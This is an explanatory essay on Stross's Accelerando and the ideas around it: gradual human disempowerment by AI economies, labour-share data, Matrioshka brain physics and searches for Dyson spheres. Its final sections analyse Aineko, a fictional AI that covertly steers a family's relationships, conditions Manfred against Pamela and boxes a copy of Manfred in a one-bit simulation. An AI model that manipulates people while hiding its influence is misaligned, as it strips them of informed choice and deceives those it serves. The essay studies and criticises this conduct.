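The non-fiction writers who have made this case came to it in their own ways. Hanson was writing about the economics of copied workers in 1994, before Stross began "Lobsters", and Bostrom reached it through the philosophy of human extinction and the philosophy of mind.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried about what competition would do to the machine minds themselves. *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, summarises the relevant pages. Artificial minds might outsource so much of their thinking that they would barely be separate individuals. They might also stop being conscious altogether, if having experiences was not the most effective way to earn a wage. A civilisation of such minds could build wonders with nobody there to enjoy them, which Bostrom called "a Disneyland with no children". This makes the second premise more alarming,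 because the minds that multiply are the profitable ones, and they may not be able to enjoy anything.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander applied the idea to companies instead of minds in *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which he describes, with some reservations, as inspired by the philosopher Nick Land. He starts with a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want to retire, and a mother wants a car to take her child to football practice. The firm increases its profits with each step as it replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with management software. Then an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into lorries that carry raw materials to other automated firms. The economy keeps growing but no longer serves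 any person.

Alexander raises the best objection to this himself. Companies exist to sell things to people, or to other companies that sell to people. Somebody also had to put up the first money, so humans should remain the "stockholders of last resort" however many funds stand in between. He sees two ways round this, both accidental. One is a closed loop, in which a steel company buys only mining robots and a robot company buys only steel, and the two grow for ever. Small loops do occur, and he mentions two sellers' pricing algorithms that drove a book on fly genetics above $20 million. One always set its price just under the other's, while the other always set its price about 27% above the first's.

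The other accident is drift, in which a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from its human owners and each layer serves the next slightly badly, so that the mine may end up doing something no human wants. Drift seems more likely than the loop, because it needs no coincidence and already happens in ordinary firms. But an owner who notices it can sell or sue, so it is mainly dangerous when owners can no longer follow what their companies do. Alexander doesn't expect his own scenario to happen, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory and change everything before an economy could form around it.

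*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument and deals most directly with law and politics. It argues that people influence the economy and the state deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also without trying, because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and obedient officials. Even cruel governments have had to keep enough people alive and cooperative. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted.

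Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight loses business to one that does not. People stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes them less able to compete and speeds up the change. The firms that gain can then spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, so voters may find it harder to use the state to protect their incomes.

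Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe outcome. In *relative disempowerment*, people live comfortably on capital or state payments while machines make a growing share of the decisions. In *absolute disempowerment*, machines outbid people for land, energy and materials, and people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. As people's share of wealth shrinks, the first outcome could turn into the second if land prices rise faster than human wealth.

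Oil states give some support to the claim about governments, since many rulers funded by oil have felt little need to consult their people. Norway, the obvious exception, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a country's institutions when the money arrives seem to matter a great deal. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and its army, and no state has yet been able to manage without its people.

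One objection is that people would have AI systems too. A loyal adviser could warn its user about what was happening, manage the user's investments and explain which political party would protect them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system do what its owner wants is not enough. A factory owner's loyal adviser would correctly say that rivals are automating and that the factory will close unless it does the same. Good advice to each person can therefore produce a result that nearly everybody dislikes, as happens with overfishing. Governments sometimes solve such problems by treaty or law, and better advice would make agreements easier to draft and police. The objection is therefore strong, but it would be much weaker if voters lost control of their governments.

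*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. It points out that gradual scenarios tend to assume technical progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. This criticism is fair, because a process that takes decades could easily be interrupted by wars, financial crashes or angry voters, and putting millions of people out of work would probably cause unrest. But an interruption would not necessarily restore people's position, since firms often automate during a recession and do not rehire when it ends.

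Other researchers have begun to treat the scenario as something to manage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart that runs from widespread use of AI, through the loss of economically viable jobs, to people being unable to afford to survive. Since no single developer or system causes this, testing models before release would do little to stop it. Most of the protection would have to come after release, from how societies adopt AI and whether they meet people's needs.

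### The American labour share in 2026

If machines were displacing people through the market, workers' share of national income would fall, and in the United States it is falling. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year since records began in 1929 that this share is below half.

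A narrower measure covers only businesses outside farming. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, reported that it fell from 66.2% at the end of 1960 to 53.7% at the beginning of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gave 53.0% for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Changes of a few tenths of a point mean little here because the bureau revises its figures. In September, Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, gave 52.8% for the second quarter, so 53.0% was a new low only because the bureau had since revised the earlier figures.

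Workers can receive a smaller share of output and still earn more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that hourly pay had risen by 1.0% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1%. That looks like slight relative disempowerment, with no sign of absolute disempowerment in the average figures.

AI is also hard to blame for much of the decline in labor's share of income. The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) dates the first sharp fall to between the late 1990s and the mid-2000s, long before today's AI. The share was then stable for a decade before it began to fall again with the pandemic, across many industries. Technology explains some of this recent fall, and the evidence that firms have gained market power is weaker. Economists disagree about how to divide self-employed people's income between work and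 capital, and about how to account for equipment wearing out, but the recent decline appears whichever method they use.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the low share mostly came before the AI boom, from ordinary automation, restrained hiring and capital spending. He saw no reason for the decline to stop at 50%. In July, Barr found little evidence that AI had destroyed jobs across the economy, though it may have made it harder for young people to enter some occupations. By November, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), he still described "relatively little displacement" but warned that rapid change could displace workers on a large scale and shift more income to investors.

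The theory is hard to test with wages. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which pay rises at first and then collapses shortly before machines can do everything. While machines do only part of a job, it can't be finished without the part left to people, so employers pay more for that part. Once machines can do that too, the wage drops to what the machine costs. Both the pessimists and the optimists would therefore expect rising pay in 2026.

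A better early sign would be machines outbidding households for things that households need. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, the economist Krugman (2026) thinks something like this has started in the market for investment. He argues that spending on AI is crowding out other investment, above all in housing and manufacturing, and that data centres employ very few people for the money spent on them. He expects slower wage growth and possibly falling real wages, but probably no mass unemployment. The money could go back into housing if the boom ended, and the data centres still belong to human shareholders. This fits the third premise, but for now people are competing with each other over what to build, which is far from a world where the bidders are machines.

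### Would successors be a loss?

"Vile Offspring" is an insult, but Moravec thought of machines as humanity's children with affection. In *Mind Children* (1988), he expected intelligent machines to look after people for a time and then leave to seek their fortunes, while humanity, like an aged parent, would "silently fade away". Few people think it a tragedy that everyone alive in 1850 has been replaced. If the new minds know more, live longer and enjoy their lives at least as much, objecting to them only because they are not made of flesh may be prejudice.

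The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), has made the case more recently. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he asked why anyone would want greater beings kept in subservience. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that succession is inevitable because nobody can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will work out how intelligence functions, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent agents will in time gain resources and power. All four claims could be true without the result being good. Sutton's case for welcoming the successors depends on their being admirable, and none of the four claims shows that they would be.

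Daniel Faggella, a writer and entrepreneur, tries to fill that gap. He wants people to build only a *worthy successor*, a mind so capable and so morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future. It would have to be conscious, among other things, which excludes Bostrom's empty Disneyland. But nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in a machine, and competitors in a market would not wait for one.

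Alexander doubts that even uploaded humans would pass, because he expects their employers to strip out love and idle thought until they are cogs in the ascended economy. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander seemed unable to see any value in people who concentrate on their work, which was odd in someone who worked so hard himself. Hanson is right that a life of absorbing work can be good, but he assumes that the worker still finds the work absorbing, and Alexander fears that an employer could edit that out.

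Hanson also compares people who recoil from such a future to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values, and thinks they should get to know the children first. The comparison also helps his opponents, because parents spend twenty years shaping a child, who usually inherits the house only after they no longer need it. In the economic version of succession, the children are shaped by profit and outbid their parents for the house while the parents are still living in it. A person can think that a future full of happy machines would be wonderful and still object to reaching it by pricing several billion people out of food.

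The objection is much weaker if no living person is harmed. Suppose everybody has a secure income, some people choose to upload, others have fewer children, and after a thousand years no biological humans are left. People who think humanity has a value of its own, as a species or a culture does, would still regret this, but those who care only about how well individual lives go would have little to complain about, so long as the successors really do have lives. They would have a strong reason to wait until somebody could tell whether they do, because a mistake might be impossible to reverse, and a few centuries' delay would matter very little to a civilisation that might last for millions of years. But waiting works only if somebody can make everyone wait, because under the premises of economic succession anyone who holds back loses their place to a competitor who does not.

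## Matrioshka brains and turning planets into computers

In *Accelerando*, minds that compete for matter and energy take apart most of the inner solar system to make *computronium*, matter rearranged to compute as much as possible for its mass. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced the idea in 1991 as a programmable material that could model almost any object.

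The Vile Offspring arrange their computronium as a *Matrioshka brain*, a set of nested shells of computers around a star, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls. Robert Bradbury, a computer scientist and futurist, came up with the design in 1997 during discussions of planet-sized computers, and wrote it up in 1999. It extended the physicist Freeman Dyson's 1960 suggestion that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures to collect the light. A Dyson sphere needs only one layer, and its owners can use the energy for any purpose. In both designs, the shells are swarms of separate objects, each in its own orbit.

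### Why the shells get colder

An engine can run on heat only when that heat flows from a hotter place to a colder one. A shell around the Sun takes in light from a surface at about 5,800 K and has to give off the same amount of energy as heat, or it would warm up until it melted. A second shell can run on that heat only if it is colder than the first. In *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a mailing-list message, Bradbury (1999) explained that each of his shells radiates only outwards, and that the last would be about as cold as the cosmic background radiation, at 2.7 K.

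Colder shells must also be bigger, because a cool surface gives off much less heat per square metre. A complete shell of radius *R* and temperature *T* radiates as much energy as it receives when 4π*R*²σ*T*⁴ = *L*, where *L* is the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. A shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun, one astronomical unit (AU), settles at 394 K, a little hotter than boiling water, and one at 30 AU, where Neptune orbits, settles at 72 K. A shell at 5 K would have a radius of more than 6,000 AU, and light would take over two months to cross it.

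Cold helps a computer because erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out this limit in 1961. At 300 K it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the Sun's whole output could power about 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) gives roughly the same figure for a structure at 290 K that is 90% efficient.

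A colder shell can erase more bits per joule, but it must be larger and so needs far more material. Expanding a shell's radius from 1 AU to 30 AU multiplies its area by 900 but its computing by only about five and a half. The astronomer Jason Wright's review *Dyson Spheres* (2020) found strongly diminishing returns from size.

Nesting shells adds very little computation. Each erasure at Landauer's limit creates the same fixed amount of entropy, which for this purpose is heat divided by temperature. The total number of erasures therefore depends on the temperatures of the incoming sunlight and the heat finally released, regardless of how many shells lie between. By a simple estimate, a shell at 1 AU could perform 0.9 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, and a second shell at 30 AU would add 4.5 × 10⁴⁷. The shell at 30 AU could perform all 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ by itself. Wright's more detailed paper, *Application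 of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023), found "little to no advantage" in nesting and concluded that the best use of a limited mass is generally a very small, hot sphere.

Bradbury had a different reason for using several shells. Each computing material has its own maximum temperature, so he put the most heat-tolerant ones near the star and those that need cold, such as superconductors, further out. This would use more of the solar system's elements and keep the computers as close together as their materials safely allowed. Wright's result does not refute this argument, though the benefits are using more materials and shortening message delays rather than getting more from the sunlight.

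### What the big numbers leave out

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which keeps enough of a record to run every step backwards, can in principle avoid this minimum energy use, so 10⁴⁷ is not a ceiling on all computing. Bradbury warned that such machines need extra circuits and extra time. Ordinary machines use far more energy than the limit requires. An Nvidia H100 uses over 200 million times as much energy for each arithmetic operation as the minimum for erasing one bit, although each operation involves many bits.

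The novel's own estimate is much less demanding. Amber says the solar system could hold about a hundred billion times as many uploads as the Earth has people. If Earth has ten billion people, each upload would get 380 kilowatts of sunlight. In "Lobsters", Stross puts the minimum for a human brain at around 10¹⁷ operations a second, which is ten thousand times Moravec's figure. A hundred H100s could do that on 70 kilowatts, and solar panels that convert a fifth of the light would supply 76. So today's chips would be just efficient enough, provided that a brain needs no more than 10¹⁷ operations a second and somebody learns how to scan one.

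Cooling is a harder problem than power. Bradbury quoted a calculation in the engineer Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems* that densely packed molecular computers would give off a trillion watts per cubic metre, more than any coolant could carry away. He concluded that nobody could keep a cubic metre of computronium running for long. Anyone turning a planet into computers would therefore have to spread the material thinly instead of making one huge chip, and Bradbury expected the radiators and cooling fluid to outweigh the computers.

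There may not be enough material for a full matrioshka brain. Mercury alone, spread over a sphere at 1 AU, would provide just over a kilogram per square metre, which might be workable. But all four rocky planets, spread over a sphere at 30 AU, would provide less than 50 grams per square metre, which is lighter than office paper. In *Matrioshka Brain*, a short 2017 paper, Leicester physics students Eddison, Marsden and colleagues also concluded that the full structure would need more resources than are available.

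Taking a planet apart seems to require surprisingly little energy. The energy needed to scatter a uniform ball of mass *M* and radius *R* against its own gravity is 3*GM*²/(5*R*), where *G* is the gravitational constant.

| Body | Energy (joules) | Time at the Sun's full output | In the novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes | Coming apart by the 2070s |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes | Broken up by the 2050s |
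| Mars | 4.9 × 10³⁰ | 3½ hours | Coming apart by the 2070s |
| Venus | 1.6 × 10³² | 5 days | A cloud of debris by the 2050s |
| Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 7 days | Spared at first, later wreckage |
| Saturn | 2.2 × 10³⁵ | 18 years | Home to the refugees |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | A job for thousands of years |

Waste heat would make this speed impossible. If 1% of the Sun's output turned into heat on Mercury's surface, the ground would reach about 30,000 K, several times hotter than the surface of the Sun. With the same 1% loss, machines that could withstand 1,000 K would need more than a century to dismantle the planet, unless they could carry the heat into space with the rock. Processing the rock would take additional energy. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about five megajoules on average, while purifying a kilogram of silicon for solar cells takes well over a hundred today.

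Dismantling Mercury with only the sunlight that falls on it would take more than 300,000 years, so the builders would have to turn the first rock they dug up into solar collectors and use those to dig up more. Their power supply would have to double 31 times to reach the Sun's full output. Physics allows this, but only with factories that can build complete copies of themselves, including the computer chips, from a planet's raw material. Nobody has built such a factory yet, though the novel has them by the middle of this century.

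### Thought per milligram

Manfred proposes all this in a bar in the first chapter. He thinks NASA is foolish to send people to Mars, which he calls "just dumb mass at the bottom of a gravity well", and wants to judge the solar system by its MIPS (millions of computer instructions per second) per milligram. He adds, "If it isn't thinking, it isn't working." He would start with the lighter bodies, such as the Moon and Mars. Bob Franklin, the investor, says the plan sounds a bit long-term.

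By this measure the Earth is nearly worthless. Even if every human brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, the planet as a whole performs little more than a hundred per kilogram. An H100, which weighs a kilogram or two, performs several trillion times more per kilogram. Forests and oceans add nothing to the Earth's score, and people add very little, because nearly all its mass is unused rock. Manfred means the measure as both a joke and a business plan. Half a century later, the minds orbiting the Sun judge the Earth the same way, as a store of silicon and rare elements that flesh-and-blood people use badly.

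The machines dismantle the planets in an order that makes physical sense. Mercury takes more energy to dismantle than the Moon but gets almost seven times as much sunlight per square metre. By the 2050s, a million billion fist-sized computers orbit inside Mercury's old path, glowing dull red. This swarm is closer to Wright's small, hot sphere than to Bradbury's large nest. By the 2070s, the machines are also dismantling Mars and the Moon and have started on the moons of Jupiter and Saturn. Stross writes that lifting Jupiter's mass into orbit would take centuries even with the Sun's entire output, which agrees with the table.

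The Earth survives for a while, "like a picturesque historic building stranded in an industrial park". But even if nobody touched it, life there would be at risk once the swarm completely surrounded the Sun. About as much energy would reach the Earth as before, but as infrared, so the planet could stay warm while its plants died for lack of visible light. The novel's general claim is that biological life cannot last within about a light year of a finished Matrioshka brain.

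People who leave in time go to Saturn's floating cities, where gravity is close to the Earth's. Others arrive as data, because the Vile Offspring simulate dead people from historical records and beam them to the refugee camps. Saturn is safe for now, mainly because it is hard to demolish and consists mostly of hydrogen and helium, which make poor computers. Amber plans to flee because she assumes it won't stay safe.

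### The router and the ruined brain

The alien router that Amber's crew visit orbits a brown dwarf, a body too small to shine like a normal star. It belongs to a network of machines that have copied themselves from one brown dwarf to the next and are connected by wormholes. Signals in the network travel no faster than light, but the wormholes shorten the distance they have to cover. The crew send copies of themselves through as data and leave their ship in orbit. Wormholes are the most speculative part of the design, since keeping one open would require negative energy, which nobody knows how to produce in quantity.

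In "Nightfall", Amber wakes in a stone bedroom, where a ghost tells her she has been dead for almost a third of a million years and is eighty thousand light years from Earth. It wants her to get rid of a monster. The ghost is lying. It speaks for a group of corporations that capture visiting minds and use them as money. The monster is her robot cat, who reckons they are about sixteen light years from home.

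The crew are inside a Matrioshka brain half a light-hour across, with four hundred times the mass of the Earth and no component bigger than a fist. It does not surround a star. An old chatbot, which the crew don't entirely trust, says the brain has outlived its original sun and now floats a third of a light year from a pair of other stars, drawing power from lasers the size of Jupiter. Most of the brain's simulated worlds have laws of physics under which a human mind could not run. Many of the scavengers there are no cleverer than people, which convinces the crew that the builders have gone.

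Amber escapes by fraud. Sadeq, a cleric in her crew, builds a simulation of his home city in Iran and fills it with mindless figures. Scavengers called the Wunch, who live by taking over other people's bodies, move into the figures, and Amber sells the simulation to the corporations as a human civilisation in return for a way out. A bankrupt corporation disguised as a giant slug travels with the crew and sends laser light through the router to push the ship home.

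On the way back, Amber guesses that the builders' own companies became so good at moving resources around that they used up the builders. She and her lover Pierre also wonder whether some early corporation built the routers to attract newcomers and fleece them. They admit they are speculating, and the civilisation might have died for other reasons. But the characters learn from the ruin that a Matrioshka brain can keep running for a very long time after it stops being useful to its builders.

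### Why nobody visits

Over lunch in 1950, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody had come to visit if other civilisations are common. Inside the ruined brain, Su Ang, another of the crew, gives the novel's answer: the builders became "too big and complex to go traveling". A mind that lives in such a brain has vast computing power and all its acquaintances close at hand, and it falls behind on everything if it leaves.

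Light delay is a bigger problem for faster minds. A signal takes about 17 minutes to cross a shell at 1 AU. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than a human, that would feel like more than thirty years, and a one-way message to the nearest star would feel like over four million. Bandwidth is also scarce, because a beam spreads out as it travels and the receiver catches less of it. When Amber's ship comes home without a powerful laser to carry its signals, it is limited to 1,200 bits a second. At that rate, even the lobsters from the first chapter, which were only a couple of gigabytes, would take five months to send.

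This is a good explanation of why most such minds would stay at home. To resolve the Fermi paradox, though, it has to hold for nearly all of them for billions of years. A civilisation that sent out simple self-copying probes, unaffected by losing contact with home, could reach every star in the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. The novel itself contains several exceptions: somebody spread the routers, the lobsters build starships, and human refugees end up settling around brown dwarfs. Staying at home also wouldn't hide a civilisation, because a computer that uses a whole star's light must give off a star's worth of heat.

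### Looking for the waste heat

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, searched for that heat around about five million stars within 1,000 light years (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024, *Project Hephaistos*). It found seven with excess infrared that had no obvious cause, all of them M dwarfs, or small, dim red stars. The infrared made up 7% to 17% of each star's apparent output, as it might if a partial swarm at 100 to 300 K were absorbing that share of its light.

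Most of the seven candidates, labelled A to G, now have ordinary explanations. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to A, B and G, and sharper radio images later showed that the one near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to observe D and E, and found a dusty galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere at the right temperature would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide from Earth, so the telescope would have shown the star and its sphere as a single point.

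Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, found strong signs of background objects near candidates B and C and suggestive ones near A. F is now the only one of the original seven candidates with no sign of a galaxy behind it. This is weak evidence for F, because the same check of archive images also found nothing obviously wrong with D or E.

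In 2024, Suazo and colleagues judged that background galaxies could explain only a minority of the candidates. As Zackrisson and colleagues explain, a suitable galaxy should lie within 3.25 arcseconds of about one star in 80,000. The original estimate applied those odds to the 200,000 stars that the WISE satellite had detected at longer infrared wavelengths, which gives two or three coincidences. But some stars were in that group only because a galaxy behind them made them look bright. Starting from all five million stars gives about 60 coincidences. This is an overestimate, since other checks would have removed most of them, but it shows that coincidence could easily account for the seven candidates.

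This search suits half-built swarms, like the one in Stross's solar system in the 2050s. A finished Matrioshka brain would hide its star completely, so the star would not be in the sample. A shell at 72 K would also shine brightest at around 40 micrometres, well beyond WISE's limit of 22. The older IRAS satellite covered some of that gap, mapping most of the sky in 1983 at wavelengths up to 100 micrometres. The physicist Richard Carrigan searched its data in 2009 and found no convincing Dyson spheres. If the ruined brain in "Nightfall" were real, sixteen light years away and as warm as 100 K, it would have been hundreds of times brighter than the faintest objects IRAS could detect.

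Astronomers have not found larger structures either. In the first chapter, Manfred says that about 70% of the ordinary matter in the Andromeda galaxy is computronium, hidden in dim objects around its edge. When Stross wrote this, astronomers still thought that such objects might make up much of the dark matter around galaxies, but later surveys have largely ruled that out for our own galaxy. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) looked for whole galaxies wrapped in cold, computing dust and found none. These results don't exclude a few very cold or very distant brains, but they count against the novel's suggestion that a Matrioshka brain is the usual fate of a tool-using species, because then some should be close enough to see.

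### Computers in orbit

Companies have recently started planning solar-powered computing in space, on a much smaller scale than a Matrioshka brain. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a design for clusters of satellites carrying its AI chips, with two prototypes planned for early 2027. The same month, the start-up Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100 chip into orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million computing satellites, which it called a first step towards harnessing the full power of the Sun.

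SpaceX's satellite fleet would be a small step toward a Matrioshka brain. If each satellite used 100 kilowatts, the fleet would use about one part in four million billion of the Sun's output, and its power use would have to double more than fifty times to match that of a Matrioshka brain. Rockets launched from Earth could supply only the first few doublings. After that, the companies would need the self-copying factories that Manfred takes for granted.

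The plans support two of Stross's physical assumptions. Cooling is manageable if the computers are spread out. A panel at 60°C radiates more than a kilowatt per square metre from its two sides combined, so an H100 needs a little over half a square metre of panel. The machines must also stay close together to exchange data quickly. Google's satellites would fly a few hundred metres apart or less, because laser links as fast as those inside a data centre need a strong signal.

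Computers in orbit could at first affect people on the ground in the opposite way from those in the novel, because they don't compete with people for farmland or grid connections. In *Accelerando*, the danger to the Earth comes later, when the computers in space need more rock than the empty planets can supply.

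## Aineko, the robot cat that steers a family

The minds that take the planets apart in *Accelerando* have little interest in people. Aineko, Manfred's robot cat, also grows far beyond human ability, but it stays close to one family for decades and returns to them centuries later. It says it has been managing their love lives to get more work out of them.

### From robot pet to superintelligence

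The name comes from Sony's Aibo, a robot dog that went on sale in 1999. In the discussion that Lebkowsky hosted, Stross said he turned "Aibo" into "Aineko" to mean "AI cat" (*neko* is Japanese for cat), and that somebody had since told him it could also mean "beautiful cat".

In "Lobsters", Aineko is a late-model Sony that Manfred improves in spare minutes, adding neural networks from an open-source kit. It hides under the dresser when he is upset. Stross hints that it contains part of a real cat. After finding a kitten with its brain scooped out, Manfred can hardly look at Aineko, because it behaves as if the kitten's stolen neural maps had ended up in its plastic skull. Pamela later suggests that Aineko could run an uploaded kitten. Three years on, in "Troubadour", her hobby of feline neuroanatomy has made it "more cat than robot", and it dreams of laser-guided mice. Bezier wanted to guide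 smart bombs with kittens that saw their targets as mice, so Pamela may have installed one of his kittens in Aineko, though the novel never confirms this.

By "Router", Aineko is travelling with Amber to the alien router, and is female because it enjoys confusing people who think all ginger cats are male. Until a couple of years earlier, Amber had taken it for a "zimboe", a machine programmed to claim awareness it doesn't have. Now it tells her that it has been carrying a decoded alien message for 216,429,052 seconds. Aineko calls this just under six years, but that many seconds is nearly seven.

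In the novel, astronomers had received two transmissions. Specialists took a decade to work out that the first was a map with directions to the router. They searched the second for prime numbers, then tried to run it as an ordinary computer program. Aineko realised that the second might be a reply to the lobsters, whose uploaded nervous systems were the only earthly components anyone had beamed into deep space. The cat treated the message as a map of a neural network built from lobster parts, ran it on an imitation of a lobster's stomach ganglion, and got it working on the 741st attempt. Within about five weeks of Aineko picking it up, the message was talking. It was translation software that lets newcomers join the alien network.

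Aineko gives Amber three reasons for telling nobody how to connect to the router. The knowledge was no help while the router was three light years away, watching the experts fail was fun, and Manfred kept treating Aineko "like a goddamn house pet". Pamela had wanted Aineko to break into Manfred's web of companies, but it refused because it dislikes people who try to use it.

In "Nightfall", Aineko is the monster that Amber's captors in the ruined alien brain want her to remove. Amber and Sadeq commit the fraud that frees the crew, but without the cat they might have had nothing to bargain with. Aineko later negotiates the founding of the first human settlements near the router and disappears into the network with a copy of Manfred.

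### The offer

In *Survivor*, the last chapter, Stross (2005) brings Aineko back about 180 years after the family left the solar system. By then Manfred is a recording in a temple, where his grandson Sirhan visits him. Sirhan and his wife Rita are raising Manfred's clone, a seven-year-old called Manni.

Aineko has received a message from beyond a distant supercluster of galaxies. The sender claims to be the other Manfred and offers to reveal who built the wormhole network. Since the message may be a trap, Aineko wants a copy of Manfred to examine it inside a sealed simulation and send out a single bit, yes or no. Aineko will then destroy the simulation with the copy inside.

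Each part of this plan has a security reason. If Aineko promised to rescue the copy after a favourable answer, the copy would have an incentive to vouch for a hostile message. Bringing the copy out could also let an attack hidden in the message escape with it. Aineko can't use its own mental model of Manfred, because that model contains too much information about Aineko. Vinge had warned that a superhuman prisoner would talk its way out of any confinement, and Aineko guards against this by letting only one bit of information out.

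In return, Aineko offers Manfred a reconstructed Pamela and promises to leave the whole family alone. Pamela tells him to refuse just as he says yes. Aineko gloats that he has given it permission to "copy and enslave" him, and Manni, who has a scythe of bone for a third arm, kills the cat's body. Manfred decides that Aineko provoked the attack so that the family would feel rid of it.

### How much did the cat arrange?

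Only part of Aineko's influence on the family appears directly in the story. Aineko boasts of the rest, or other characters have good reason to suspect it.

| Event | What the story shows | What Aineko says | What characters believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manfred and Pamela's divorce | Software running partly on the cat conditions him against her | It split them up because "a contented Manfred is an idle Manfred" | Pamela suspects it scripted much of their history |
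| Amber's change of partner | "Survivor" mentions it only through Sirhan | Nothing specific | Sirhan is certain the cat turned her away from his father |
| Sirhan's unhappy childhood | His parents put him through many simulated childhoods | Nothing specific | Sirhan sometimes wonders if the cat was partly responsible |
| The raising of Manni | Sirhan and Rita bring up a clone of Manfred | Raising Macxes has been "a good hobby" | Pamela thinks it is breeding their minds |
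| The attack on the cat | Manni kills its body, and a triumphant laugh lingers | Nothing | Manfred thinks it planned this |

The divorce is the best-supported part of Aineko's confession, but the evidence for it is incomplete. In "Troubadour", electrodes in Manfred's brain make him feel revulsion and shame when he dreams of Pamela. The software controlling them is his own *metacortex*, a cloud of programs that extends his mind and borrows computing power from nearby machines, including the cat. Its stated purpose is to help him through the divorce. He has already left Pamela by then, after repeated rows about screening their embryo for genetic faults, so the conditioning could have kept them apart but can't have caused the separation unless it began earlier than the chapter says.

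In the same chapter, Manfred senses that something outside him and Pamela drove them apart. But in "Survivor" he objects that Aineko wasn't even conscious then, and Pamela asks if he is sure. Aineko might have interfered without being conscious, since a program can pursue a goal without being aware of it. The cat might also be claiming credit for something Manfred's own software did.

The testimony that Aineko steered the family is unreliable. Aineko confesses while trying to make the family hate it enough to let go. Pamela, its main accuser, is a reconstruction Aineko made from its own memories, so it could have planted the accusation in her. It taunts her that she has no evidence it is lying.

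### The sock puppet

In a 2013 blog post, *Crib Sheet: Accelerando*, Stross wrote that Aineko is a vast, calculating AI rather than a talking cat, and that it has found people easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a furry toy. He described its body as "a sock puppet wielded by an abusive monster".

The disguise works on Manfred and Pamela for years. They let the cat sleep on the pillow, answer their calls, and access the devices that store their memories. By the time they realize what it is, it can simulate them better than they understand themselves. Rita isn't fooled, but only because Amber had warned the family long before.

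In the same post, Stross called Aineko the book's "narrative perspective", which makes the evidence about the family even weaker. The narrator of "Troubadour" does greet the reader as "human", and "Survivor" opens with a voice wondering who "we'll" find. If Aineko is telling the story, even the passages that seem to show its innocence, such as the one in which it watches Manfred's nightmares without caring about them, are its own account. In a May 2026 comment, cstross wrote that by the end of the novel humanity survives only as simulations or memories recalled by "something arguably not alive". He didn't name the cat, but the description would fit a machine narrator remembering its former owners.

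### Covert steering

Sirhan accuses Aineko of planning its conversations so that people do what it wants while "thinking it was their idea all along". This is *covert steering*, which means getting people to serve the steerer's purpose by secretly arranging what they know, feel or can choose from, so that they mistake the result for their own decision. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum similarly define manipulation as hidden influence.

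Persuasion gives people reasons they can examine. Coercion changes their choices through threats they are aware of, and service pursues a goal they have set. A navigation app serves the driver when it finds the fastest route home. It steers the driver when it gives a longer route past a restaurant that pays for the traffic and calls that route the fastest. A useful check is whether the method would still work if it were announced in advance. A sound argument or a threat would, but the detour would fail if the driver knew about it.

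Aineko uses its cruder methods when it first asks Manni to fetch his father. It offers him a story, threatens to rip his face off, and then purrs round his ankles, and the boy calls for his mother.

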